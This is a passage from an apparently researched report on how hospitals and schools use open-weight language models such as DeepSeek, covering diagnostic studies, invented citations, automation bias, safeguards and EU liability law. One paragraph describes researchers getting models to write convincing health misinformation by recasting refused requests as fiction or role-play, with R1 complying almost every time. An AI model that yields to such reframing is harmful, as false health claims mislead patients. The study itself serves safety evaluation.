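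R1 gave a fully correct diagnosis for 64 per cent of the patients, the same as the best GPT version. The worst scored 45 per cent. With only 47 patients, each figure could be off by about 14 percentage points, and the differences between models were not statistically significant. Most of the other answers were partly right, but usually missed a second illness or went beyond the evidence, such as by naming a specific type of ovarian tumour when the notes established only that it was benign. No model was completely wrong about more than three patients.

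The models were better at handling information already in the record. R1 was 98 per cent accurate at extracting facts from discharge summaries, but only 84 per cent accurate at summarising and 85 per cent at drawing conclusions. These results suggest that R1 is better suited to finding information in a long file than to interpreting it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis*, looked at what happens when doctors see the model's answer. They took 200 consecutive emergency intensive care admissions from 2023 at a hospital in Guangzhou and had three senior doctors agree on the correct diagnosis for each. Three interns then worked from the same admission data, with and without the full R1:

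| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Interns alone | 68% | 11.3 minutes |
| Interns, then R1, then a final decision by the interns | 79% | 7.0 minutes |
| R1 alone | 86% | 2.1 minutes |

With R1's help, the interns improved by 11 points but still did worse than R1 alone. R1 diagnosed 172 patients correctly and the assisted interns 158, so the interns must have rejected a correct diagnosis at least 14 times. Giving a doctor the final say therefore doesn't guarantee that the better diagnosis is chosen. The interns were junior doctors, though, and experienced ones would presumably have gained less. It is also unclear why the assisted interns were faster, since they were supposed to make their own diagnosis before reading R1's.

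Results in narrower specialties vary widely. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-designed study of liver scans covering 300 past lesions and 126 new ones. DeepSeek's V3 classified the lesions better than junior radiologists and matched senior ones in diagnosing liver cancer. In another study, R1 sorted 48 per cent of non-critical emergency patients correctly, against 74 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios*, R1 got 10 per cent of difficult scan cases right and 30 per cent entirely wrong. The much newer closed model GPT-5.3 did about as badly, so open weights are unlikely to be the cause.

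Paperwork looks like a more promising use. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round notes for patients with acute poisoning, based on the same real records. DeepSeek's notes scored higher than ChatGPT's and the doctors'. This was a retrospective study at one hospital, and better-written notes are not necessarily safer.

### Trials with clinicians and patients

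Few researchers have run randomised trials of DeepSeek, which assign people by chance to work with or without the model. Zhang and colleagues found three among 353 original studies of DeepSeek, two on clinical decisions and one on patient education. None of the three trials measured an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival or complications. Two-thirds of the 353 studies were of low quality, often because they relied on exam questions or invented cases.

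Trials of other language models give little reason to assume the results would be good. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the earlier evidence on whether they improve doctors' diagnoses as "limited and mixed". In a 2026 trial in rheumatology, doctors who used Prof. Valmed, a model certified in the EU, worked faster but no more accurately (RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026)). Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports that o1 by itself found the correct or a very close diagnosis in 67 per cent of early emergency cases, against 50 to 55 per cent for physicians. But much of such an advantage can disappear when a person makes the final decision, as Huang's interns show.

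The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from a hospital, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that used a local DeepSeek system to check nursing records. The share of records with missing information fell from 7.2 to 1.8 per cent, and the share with contradictions fell from 9.4 to 0.7 per cent. The nurses also spent less time checking records.

Patients' families may also like DeepSeek's answers. In *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals’ Q&A capabilities*, DeepSeek's replies to questions from relatives of intensive care patients scored higher than clinicians' replies for completeness, empathy and satisfaction. Accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. Hospitals should be careful, because a worried relative will find it harder to question a wrong answer when the reply is warm and thorough.

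### Invented facts

A language model produces likely text, and a false statement can be as likely as a true one. Researchers writing in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, asked whether Chinese hospitals had adopted DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". They warned that its "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" could lead to substantial clinical risk, The Star reports.

Yang and colleagues measured how often models invent references by asking them to support false medical claims with journal citations. Of the 600 references the models supplied, 56 per cent did not exist, and another 8.5 per cent existed but did not support the claim. DeepSeek's V3 invented the most, at 73 per cent, while the best GPT version invented 39 per cent. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because for most of the claims there is no honest paper to cite.

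In the diagnosis test, by contrast, all the completely wrong answers came from faulty reasoning about facts in the record, and none came from an invented fact. So the risk of invention seems greatest when a model has to supply information from memory, which is a good argument for using retrieval and giving staff links to the original documents. A hospital also can't rely on checks for invented facts to find wrong diagnoses.

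### When doctors stop checking

Most hospitals rely on a doctor to catch the model's mistakes. How well this works depends on three numbers:

errors that get through = documents per day × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a hospital's model drafts 2,000 documents a day and 2 per cent contain an error that could harm a patient. Doctors who catch 90 per cent of these errors let through 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 4 a day. The invented figures below show what happens when the doctors grow used to good drafts and check less carefully:

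| Situation | Errors before checking | Share caught | Errors that get through each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors check carefully | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| Doctors check less carefully | 40 | 70% | 12 |
| Better model, but doctors check less carefully | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| Doctors write everything themselves, with errors in 0.4% of finished documents | – | – | 8 |

In the third row, the new model makes half as many errors as the old one, yet more of them get past the doctors than with the old model and careful doctors. A better model can therefore leave patients worse off if it makes staff more trusting. The last row shows that doctors also make mistakes without AI. In this example, the model is safer than no model only while the doctors remain attentive.

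A hospital can measure the share of errors its staff catch by adding known errors to test drafts and counting how many they notice. It can also use some of the time it saves for checking. If West China Hospital's figure of 16 minutes saved per record is accurate, two minutes of careful reading would still leave most of that saving. In an emergency there may be no time to spare. In *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*, Shen reports the researchers' concern that unreliable output adds to clinicians' burden when decisions are urgent.

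Huang and colleagues want human supervision at every step and safeguards against automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought. Duan Tao, who heads the medical AI centre at East Hospital, expects human involvement to eventually fall below 10 per cent in some workflows. Safety in those workflows would then depend almost entirely on the model's error rate.

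### Patient data and missing filters

Privacy is the main medical argument for open weights. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology* (2025), by Chang, Xu and Wei of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, lists data privacy, cost and the difficulty of understanding how a model reached its answer among the chief obstacles to using language models in practice. Yang and colleagues go further and describe local installation as "intrinsically compliant" with strict health privacy rules.

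Running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy, because it also creates a new store of sensitive data. The server may keep every prompt, including the patient's notes, and the retrieval system may hold copies of old cases. If anyone on the hospital network can reach the server without a password, a single stolen laptop could expose thousands of patients' records. To keep this data private, a hospital has to restrict access, delete prompts it doesn't need and keep the server off the public internet.

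A self-hosting hospital must also supply its own external guardrails, for example to stop a patient-facing chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose or to direct a suicidal patient to a person. But Yang's results suggest that hospitals lose less than one might expect by going without the developer's guardrails. The team asked each model for convincing false health information and, if it refused, presented the request as fiction or as role-play of a doctor who blogs. R1 complied in 49 of 50 cases, even though the researchers used DeepSeek's own hosted service. The best GPT version complied in 35.

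The table separates problems that any language model brings from those that depend on who holds the weights:

| Problem | With a closed, hosted model | With a self-hosted open model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts and poor reasoning | Present | Present, and possibly worse in the small versions |
| Doctors who stop checking | Present | Present |
| Leaked patient data | The provider or the connection may leak them | The hospital's own server may leak them |
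| Weak or missing filters | The provider maintains them | The hospital has to install them |
| Change of version | The provider can replace a version the hospital has tested | A faulty or outdated version stays until someone replaces it |
| Effects of fine-tuning | Limited to what the provider allows | The hospital can weaken safeguards without noticing |

Many hospitals chose R1 in early 2025, and most of the clinical evidence concerns R1 and V3. A hospital that upgrades to V4 Pro gets a more capable model that has had far less medical testing.

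### Rules for medical use

China's health authorities say AI should assist medical staff but not replace them. The rules are strictest on prescriptions. Trial regulations for online consultations, issued in 2022, require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription and forbid using AI to generate one automatically. A model may still suggest a drug, as 23 of the 58 installations in Jiang's review were meant to do. But if a doctor approves 100 suggestions an hour with one click each, the rule does little to protect the patient.

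Online care companies describe similar limits. Wang Shirui, who runs the online medical company 未来医生, says that a human doctor reviews every AI output (杨 (2026), in *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）*). The company delivered 2.3 million services this way in a year, so the safety of this approach depends heavily on how long doctors spend on each review.

Fewer rules cover testing a model before a hospital uses it. Jiang and colleagues note that China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly bind the companies that provide the technology. The measures cover only services offered to the public, so a tool for hospital staff may fall outside them. Jiang and colleagues want hospitals to be required to publish how they tested a model, with independent checks of the results. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* lists China's guidance on evaluating medical device software that uses deep learning among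 the relevant policy documents.

Prof. Valmed is an example of the European alternative, in which a regulator clears a particular product for a stated medical purpose. Downloaded weights have no such clearance. A hospital that connects V4 Pro to its records has built a new system, and somebody would have to test all of it, including the retrieval program and the screen.

Pressure to adopt AI is also growing. National guidelines from November 2025 call for AI to be widely used in primary care and specialist decisions by 2027 and to reach nearly all local clinics by 2030. Clinics that have to meet these dates are the least likely to have staff who can test a model. It would make more sense for a regional hospital or health authority to validate one version and share the results. Open weights make this easy because every clinic can run the same file.

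## How are schools and universities using open-weight models, and with what safeguards?

Many Chinese universities run open-weight models on their own servers and give students and staff free access. Schools mostly use finished products hosted by another organisation, and reports seldom name the underlying model. Most of the protections education authorities ask for, such as filters and alerts about pupils in distress, are built into the product around the model, so a school that downloads the weights has to build them itself. Almost none of the evidence on how AI affects learning comes from studies of open-weight models.

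### Chinese universities since early 2025

City University of Hong Kong had R1 running on campus by 7 February 2025, 18 days after DeepSeek released it. *CityUHK Launches DeepSeek R1 AI on Campus* (Man, 2025) reports that all students and staff could use it through the university's chatbot. Renmin University in Beijing installed the full 671-billion-parameter model for teaching, research and administration. *RUC Launches Local DeepSeek AI Service* (Renmin University of China, 2025) reports that more than 40 departments got access on the first day of the new semester. Xi'an Jiaotong University added R1 to an assistant that already offered several models, for tasks such as summarising research papers (XJTU, 2025).

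Wuhan University of Technology reserved its local copy of R1 for departments with sensitive data and recommended a public cloud copy for everyday teaching and study. People had to apply for either version. The university approved applications in batches to avoid overloading the system, starting with major research projects and teaching pilots.

Some of the "full" installations may also have been compressed. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* points out that R1 at 8 bits per parameter is too big for a standard server with eight processors. The weights take up 671 gigabytes, and eight 80-gigabyte processors hold only 640. A university with one such server had to store the weights in fewer bits, which may have reduced the model's quality.

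Universities launched courses on DeepSeek just as quickly. Shenzhen University announced one that also covered security, privacy and ethics, and Zhejiang University began its own in February, according to The Star's *Chinese universities launch DeepSeek courses to capitalise on AI boom* (2025). Shenzhen University says its course includes practical exercises with Tencent Cloud's tools, supported by a local installation. There is little public information on what students learned. National policy now aims to make AI a basic course for all university students, according to the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026).

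By 2026 DeepSeek had become one of several choices. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *本地大模型API使用文档*, a guide to its local service, lists DeepSeek V3.2 beside models from MiniMax, Z.AI and Alibaba. Users apply for an API key that expires. The university limits DeepSeek to 32,000 tokens at a time, presumably to save memory, while Alibaba's much smaller Qwen model accepts 256,000.

Other universities give out free tokens. The University of Science and Technology of China gives every student and staff member 100 million tokens a day to use on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, and Tongji University gives the same amount per week (Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential* (2026)). A chatbot conversation might use a few thousand tokens, so nobody could use 100 million a day by chatting. The allowance is mainly useful for running code and AI agents. It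 is unclear how many of these models the universities run themselves and how many they buy as a service.

### What schools do with AI

The main uses are similar at every level of education, but the evidence that an open-weight model is involved is much better for universities:

| Use | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Campus assistant | City University of Hong Kong's chatbot | R1 on its own servers |
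| Administration | Renmin University's departments | R1 on its own servers |
| Teaching about AI | Shenzhen University's course | DeepSeek |
| Help with homework | A sixth-grade pupil in Shenyang | Doubao, a hosted app |
| Marking and feedback | Programming classes at Beijing No. 35 High School | Not named |
| Lesson preparation | A lesson on citizens' rights at Beijing No. 13 | Not named |

The school examples come from two articles by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in describing national policy as a success. At Beijing No. 13, a program analyses weeks of homework, quiz results and classroom participation, then drafts questions for pupils at different levels. Teachers revise the questions before using them, according to *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026). At No. 35, a programming teacher used to read every pupil's code line by line and now starts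 from the program's assessment.

Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) describes more modest use in Shenyang, where classes at one primary school share a few tablets. When an image generator drew a character named Kitty as a cat, an English teacher there used the mistake to teach pupils about the tool's limits. DeepSeek is present in Chinese classrooms, and Zou (2025), in *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools*, lists it with ChatGPT among the tools becoming more widely used. However, pupils may be using DeepSeek's app rather than a school-run copy of its open-weight model.

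### Public models and small models

Apertus, the Swiss public model, is an obvious candidate for schools outside China because an education authority can examine its published training data. EPFL's *Apertus* describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allows educational use. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller version takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop.

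Education is a stated aim of the Apertus project, but EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes uses only in other fields. For example, the canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to prepare local political news.

Small models also work offline, as the cassava app in East Africa does, which would suit a school with a poor connection. They are less capable, though. On the index Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. A weak model may be good enough to make vocabulary exercises but a poor choice for explaining a proof to a pupil who can't tell when the explanation is wrong.

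### What the authorities ask for

In 2023 UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published the first attempt at a global standard for generative AI in education. It proposed considering a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class, mandatory protection of personal data, and checks by schools and universities on the tools they adopt (UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools*).

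China sets limits by school stage instead. Under the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), the rules are:

| Stage | What pupils may do |
|---|---|
| Primary school | Not use open-ended generation by themselves, though teachers may use it in class |
| Middle school (grades 7–9) | Explore the logic of generated content to a moderate extent |
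| High school (grades 10–12) | Carry out exploratory projects that include how the technology works |

Local authorities keep a list of approved tools. Teachers may not let AI answer pupils' questions directly, and may not enter personal data or exam questions into it. The sixth-grade pupil in Shenyang, who is still at primary school, uses Doubao to check difficult mathematics problems. This seems to break the rule unless an adult supervises, yet Xinhua presents it as a good example.

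Policy has also moved toward more automation. The Chinese Ministry of Education's 2026 plan promotes automating marking, question answering and tutoring, less than a year after the guide told teachers not to hand pupils' questions over to AI. In November 2026 the ministry added AI literacy to the assessment of schools and pupils and called for regular monitoring of misuse, according to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026).

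Chinese universities write their own rules. Peking University (2026) sets entry standards for models used on campus, classifies data by sensitivity and specifies who is responsible for violations. On 10 March 2026 it gave a beginners' lecture on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and sent the whole university a safety warning about it the same day.

England has the most detailed requirements for products. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets standards mainly for companies that supply schools. Filters should work throughout a conversation, in several languages and on images, and adjust to the pupil's age. The product should record prompts and responses, and alert staff when a pupil seeks harmful material or discloses something worrying. It should monitor for signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, sudden use at night and refusal to end a session, and direct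 the pupil to a person.

Under the standards, the product should also start with hints, ask the pupil to try a step, and show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should enforce time limits and avoid phrases such as "I think", which could make it seem like a person.

China and England differ on whether pupils should use AI for emotional support. The Chinese guide lets pupils confide in an AI assistant about anxiety, under the guidance of teachers and parents. The English standards tell suppliers not to draw pupils into personal conversations. The English position seems safer for a self-hosted model, because the school may have no working system for noticing when a conversation becomes serious.

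### What a school has to build when it self-hosts

A hosted service is not automatically suitable for schools. DeepSeek's ordinary API returns text and offers an optional safety check, but doesn't know a pupil's age or whom to call. The middle column below therefore describes a product that follows the English standards:

| Safeguard | Hosted product for schools | Weights on the school's own server |
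|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The supplier includes and updates it | The school adds it; only the model's trained refusals come with the weights |
| Logging | The supplier provides logs and readable reports | The school sets up logs and decides who may read them |
| Age limits | The supplier offers settings by age | The school connects the model to its pupil accounts |
| Alerts about distress | The supplier detects signs and notifies the safeguarding lead | The school builds and tests a detector |
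| Hints before answers | Part of the product | The school writes instructions and checks whether pupils get round them |
| Pupils' data kept out of training | Depends on the supplier's terms | Met, unless the school shares the data |
| Testing new versions | The supplier tests before each release | The school tests, but chooses when to change version |

Suppliers say they provide most of these safeguards. THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026) reports that Microsoft has described its protections and the controls available to administrators. Oak National Academy, which makes a lesson-planning assistant for teachers in England, says its tools exceed the Department for Education's safety standards (Urquhart, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*). Both describe their own products, so a school should still ask for test results.

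Installing a filter is fairly easy, since free ones exist. The alerts are much harder. Suppose 1,000 pupils send 10,000 messages a day, and 5 of the messages show real distress. A detector catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

share of alerts that are real = 4 ÷ (4 + 100) ≈ 4%

Reading 104 alerts at three minutes each would take someone more than five hours a day, and they would probably start to skim. If the school makes the detector less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent, false alerts fall to about 10, but the detector might catch 2 distressed pupils instead of 4. These numbers are invented, but every school faces this trade-off. A supplier with hundreds of schools can improve its detector using far more cases than one school will ever have.

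English schools already have a general duty to have suitable filters and monitoring and to review how well they work, under statutory guidance cited in *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026). Since September 2026 they have had to carry out this review every year, according to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026). Many are not ready to build their own system. School leaders told a parliamentary committee that month that they were struggling to respond to AI, as Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026) reports. For most schools, self-hosting makes sense only if a local authority or supplier runs the model for many of them.

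### Does it help pupils learn?

*Friend or foe?* (2026), a report by the European Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, concludes that AI's effect on learning depends on how pupils use it. In experiments, pupils who engaged with the answers and added their own understanding learned more, while those who copied the answers without thinking could learn less. The report says that PISA 2025, the international survey of 15-year-olds, confirms this. A survey is weaker evidence than an experiment, because pupils who copy answers may already have been doing worse.

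The best-known experiment used a closed model, GPT-4. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised mathematics, then tested them without it. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those with only their books and notes, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. A version with teacher-written hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm, but did not improve exam results. These findings support the English rule on hints, and show why a school can't judge a tutor by how well pupils do while using it.

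There are few studies of open-weight models in education, and most do not directly measure how schools use them. *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?* (2025) tests DeepSeek's V3 on computing through DeepSeek's hosted service. *Large Language Models for Education and Research* (2025) reports a survey of students', teachers' and researchers' opinions. Of the respondents, 87.5 per cent used ChatGPT daily and 20.8 per cent used DeepSeek. They rated ChatGPT 4 for preparing lectures and DeepSeek 3. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 24 people. Neither study shows whether anyone learned more.

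The Turkish result probably carries over to open models, since both groups used GPT-4 and the difference came from the instructions it was given. A school that downloads weights and adds only a plain chat window is giving students something close to the version that did harm. Xinhua reports that Yu Shengquan of Beijing Normal University warns of a "cognitive short-circuit" if AI takes over tasks meant to develop children's thinking.

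### Marking errors

Errors in marking do different damage depending on whether they are random. If a model's marks are typically off by *e* points in either direction, the error in a pupil's average over *n* pieces of work is about

e ÷ √n

If *e* is 6 points, the random error in the average of nine pieces of homework is 2 points, so random errors matter most in a single exam. Consistent errors matter in both exams and homework because averaging doesn't reduce them. If the model consistently takes 3 points from pupils who write in a second language, their average will be 3 points too low whether it marks nine pieces or ninety.

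The Chinese Ministry of Education's guide suggests using AI to mark homework but rules out using the AI's output directly as an assessment. A teacher who checks only the surprising marks will miss a small, consistent bias. Marking a sample without seeing the model's marks, then comparing the two sets of marks by group, helps to catch it. Open weights also help because the school can keep the exact version that marked the work and run it again if a pupil appeals.

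### Unequal capacity

Shanghai Jiao Tong University has its own computing platform, and Sichuan University is building a data centre with China Unicom. Ordinary schools have nothing comparable, and free weights do little to make up for that. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 24 per cent named maintenance and updates as a challenge, and 23 per cent named deployment. A school with one part-time technician would presumably find both harder than developers do.

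China's 2026 plan calls for support for rural schools, a shared national computing platform for education, and state-developed models for each school stage, partly to avoid duplication. Sharing one tested system would also spread the cost of the filters and alerts, which small schools are even less able to afford than the hardware. *China's Elite Universities Double Down on AI Leadership* (2026) reports that the World Bank recommends that poorer countries introduce AI in three phases.

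### History and civics

Slanted answers matter more in history and civics than in mathematics, because pupils often can't check them. Self-hosting a model like R1 doesn't remove its political slant, because the censorship is in the weights. Filters for harmful content won't help either, since a polite answer that leaves out a massacre has no harmful content to block.

The slant can also enter when teachers use a model to prepare lessons, even if pupils never see the model. For the lesson on citizens' rights at Beijing No. 13, the teacher used the AI system to develop case studies on smart-home privacy and AI-generated fake news. Both are reasonable topics, but a model that avoids protest and censorship will not suggest cases about them, and a busy teacher may not notice that they are missing.

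This is partly intended in China, where the Ministry of Education's plan calls for models built for "ideological and political education". A school elsewhere that uses a Chinese model for these subjects should give it the textbook passages to work from and compare its answers with those of a model from another country. Older pupils could make the comparison themselves, in two languages if they can, and would learn about both the event and the models.

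## Who is accountable when a public service runs an open-weight model?

A hospital or school that downloads a model and builds its own tool is usually responsible for that tool. No other organisation observes the tool in use, and under EU law the institution can count as the tool's provider, its manufacturer or both. The developer of the weights has duties too, but an injured patient would struggle to get compensation from that developer. The EU's rules on high-risk uses start in December 2027 at the earliest, while its new rules on compensation cover products first sold or used from 9 December 2026.

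### From developer to doctor

A typical chain from the developer of an open-weight model to the person who uses it has five links:

| Link | What it knows | What it can change | Main duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, but not who uses it | Later versions | Those of a general-purpose model provider |
| Modifier | Its own data and changes | The weights it passes on | None as a model provider, unless the change is very large |
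| Host or vendor | Its customers and their traffic | Filters, logs and the version on offer | Provider duties, if it sells a high-risk system under its own name |
| Institution | Its patients or pupils, its records and how its staff work | What the tool does, and who checks it | Deployer duties, plus provider duties if it builds the system |
| Doctor or teacher | The person in front of them | A single draft or mark | Professional duties under national law |

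The people who use the model directly have the least control over it. A teacher can correct one mark but can't tell that an update has lowered everyone's marks by two points. DeepSeek could investigate such a fault in its model, but only if someone reported it.

### What moves to the institution when it self-hosts

A hospital that buys a finished product relies on the vendor to choose the weights, test the system, write the instructions and install corrections. The vendor may also learn of a fault from another customer. A hospital that downloads the weights has to do all of this work itself. An outside company that handles a hospital's patient records also has its own legal duty to secure them and report a breach, but a hospital that hosts the model itself has no such partner.

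The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the working tool built around the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm note, discusses the one-third test for whether fine-tuning creates a new model. A hospital's fine-tuning will almost never be large enough to meet that test, but the hospital can become the provider of a high-risk system even without fine-tuning.

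According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an organisation takes over a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A school that starts using a general chatbot to grade final exams would be changing its purpose in this way. An institution that builds a high-risk system from bare weights and uses it under its own name is the provider from the start.

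It is still unclear how much modification counts as substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was working on guidelines about this and about responsibility along the chain.

When an organisation takes over an existing system, the original provider must share documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information and help they will give. This rule exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose AI models, even under an open licence.

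This rule will be awkward for a hospital that downloads DeepSeek's V4, because its only agreement with DeepSeek is the MIT licence, which doesn't oblige DeepSeek to provide any help. A developer can hardly negotiate with thousands of anonymous downloaders. A standard public document might satisfy the rule, but the Act leaves this unclear, and a breach can lead to a fine.

### High-risk uses and their dates

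Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. For many of the uses listed in the Act, public bodies must also assess how the system could affect people's rights before they start using it.

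In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates:

| Systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | Grading, admissions, eligibility for healthcare, sorting emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products under Annex I that need an outside safety assessment | Many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
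| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Either kind | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the rules take effect are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This could discourage improvements. A private clinic might keep an outdated model because replacing it would bring the whole system under the rules.

Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the July regulation clarifies that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

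In education, what matters is whether the output affects a pupil's future. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Proposing grades for tests that count towards a final mark | Correcting a learner's pronunciation, if teachers don't use the results for grades |
| Recommending a beginner or advanced class to the teacher | Suggesting courses to a pupil who is choosing for themselves |
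| Watching for cheating during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| Assessing applications for admission | Answering general questions about admission |

A tutoring tool can move from the right column to the left without any change to its software. If a teacher starts using its progress reports to decide final grades, that use resembles one of the Commission's high-risk examples. A school therefore has to track how staff use its tools as well as which tools it has bought.

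Health has similar borderline cases. In a European Commission example, a public system that invites people to breast screening is high-risk if it also decides who is eligible, but not if it only identifies people who may need preventive care.

### When a hospital's tool is a medical device

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices. A program that only stores or transmits records is not a device. A tool that summarises notes may or may not be one, depending largely on what the hospital says it is for.

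Medical device law is one of the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside assessment. A component can qualify even if safety is not its purpose, a principle the July regulation confirmed. In the guidelines' example, AI that saves fuel in a gas boiler counts if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The guidelines came out in draft on 19 May. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are not strictly binding but will influence regulators.

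The EU's 2017 medical device law lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without outside assessment by a notified body if the hospital meets the basic safety requirements, has a quality management system, can show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and doesn't transfer the device to another organisation. Because such a device needs no outside assessment, the AI Act's high-risk rules for products seem not to apply to it either. Hospital-built tools would then get less outside scrutiny than commercial ones, even though hospitals usually have less experience of building software.

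American law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. A summary with links to the original notes meets the review requirement better than an unexplained recommendation. A chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

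China's medical products regulator classifies medical AI software by the kind of data it analyses. Under its 2021 guidance, software that analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose is itself a medical device, but software that works only on patients' descriptions of their symptoms or the written conclusions of reports is not. Many of the DeepSeek installations that help with paperwork therefore probably fall outside device regulation, even though a sentence missing from that paperwork can be as dangerous as a misread scan.

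### Compensation under the new EU directive

The AI Act provides for fines, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives injured people a right to compensation. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Software counts as a product, whether the user downloads it or uses it through the cloud.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Its recitals (the explanatory introduction) rule out claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. A patient who gets the wrong drug can therefore claim, but a pupil wrongly failed by a biased marking tool usually can't, and someone whose medical record leaks has to rely on data protection law.

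The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. DeepSeek published the finished V4 Pro in August, so any claim about the model itself falls under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product. A hospital tool built on V4 Pro and first used in January 2027 is a new product under the new rules.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity, which would normally cover a volunteer who publishes a small model. DeepSeek's position is less clear. Under the recitals, putting free software on a public download site is not commercial by itself, which favours DeepSeek. But the directive treats a free product as commercial if a company supplies it in the course of business, and DeepSeek sells access to the same models. The patient seems to have the better argument, though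 no court has decided the point. Courts may also have to decide whether a weights file on its own is software, because the directive doesn't cover mere information.

The exemption doesn't protect a company that builds free software into its own commercial product, and the company can be liable for the software's faults even when the original author is not. Public funding doesn't exempt a hospital either. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and under the recitals, products made for publicly funded services count as commercial.

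### A missing allergy

Suppose a hospital in the EU downloads a model in early 2027 and fine-tunes it on old discharge summaries. Doctors had often left allergies out of those summaries because the form had a separate box for them, so the model learns to leave them out. It drafts a summary for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy and omits the allergy. A busy doctor signs the summary. The patient's family doctor relies on it and prescribes a penicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

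#### Who could have prevented it?

The developer could have warned that the model sometimes omits facts, but it couldn't know about the hospital's form. The hospital's technical team had the best chance to prevent the omission, because it chose the training examples. It could also have used an ordinary program to copy the allergy field into every summary without relying on the model. Both doctors could have caught the omission by checking the full record or asking the patient.

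Testing might not have caught it. If the model omits an allergy in a share *p* of the relevant summaries, the chance that a test on *n* of them finds no omission is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If there were one omission in every 500 records, a test on 100 records would find no omissions 82 per cent of the time. The hospital would need to test about 1,500 records of patients with allergies for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A large hospital could test that many, but a small one would have to rely more on the copied field and on checks after launch.

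#### Who can reconstruct it?

Only the hospital can, provided it kept the exact weights, the prompt, the draft and the signed version. It can then repeat the request, several times if the output varies, and compare the results:

| What the hospital finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The prompt didn't contain the allergy | The program that fetches records |
| Both the original and the fine-tuned model omit it | A weakness in the original model, or unclear instructions |
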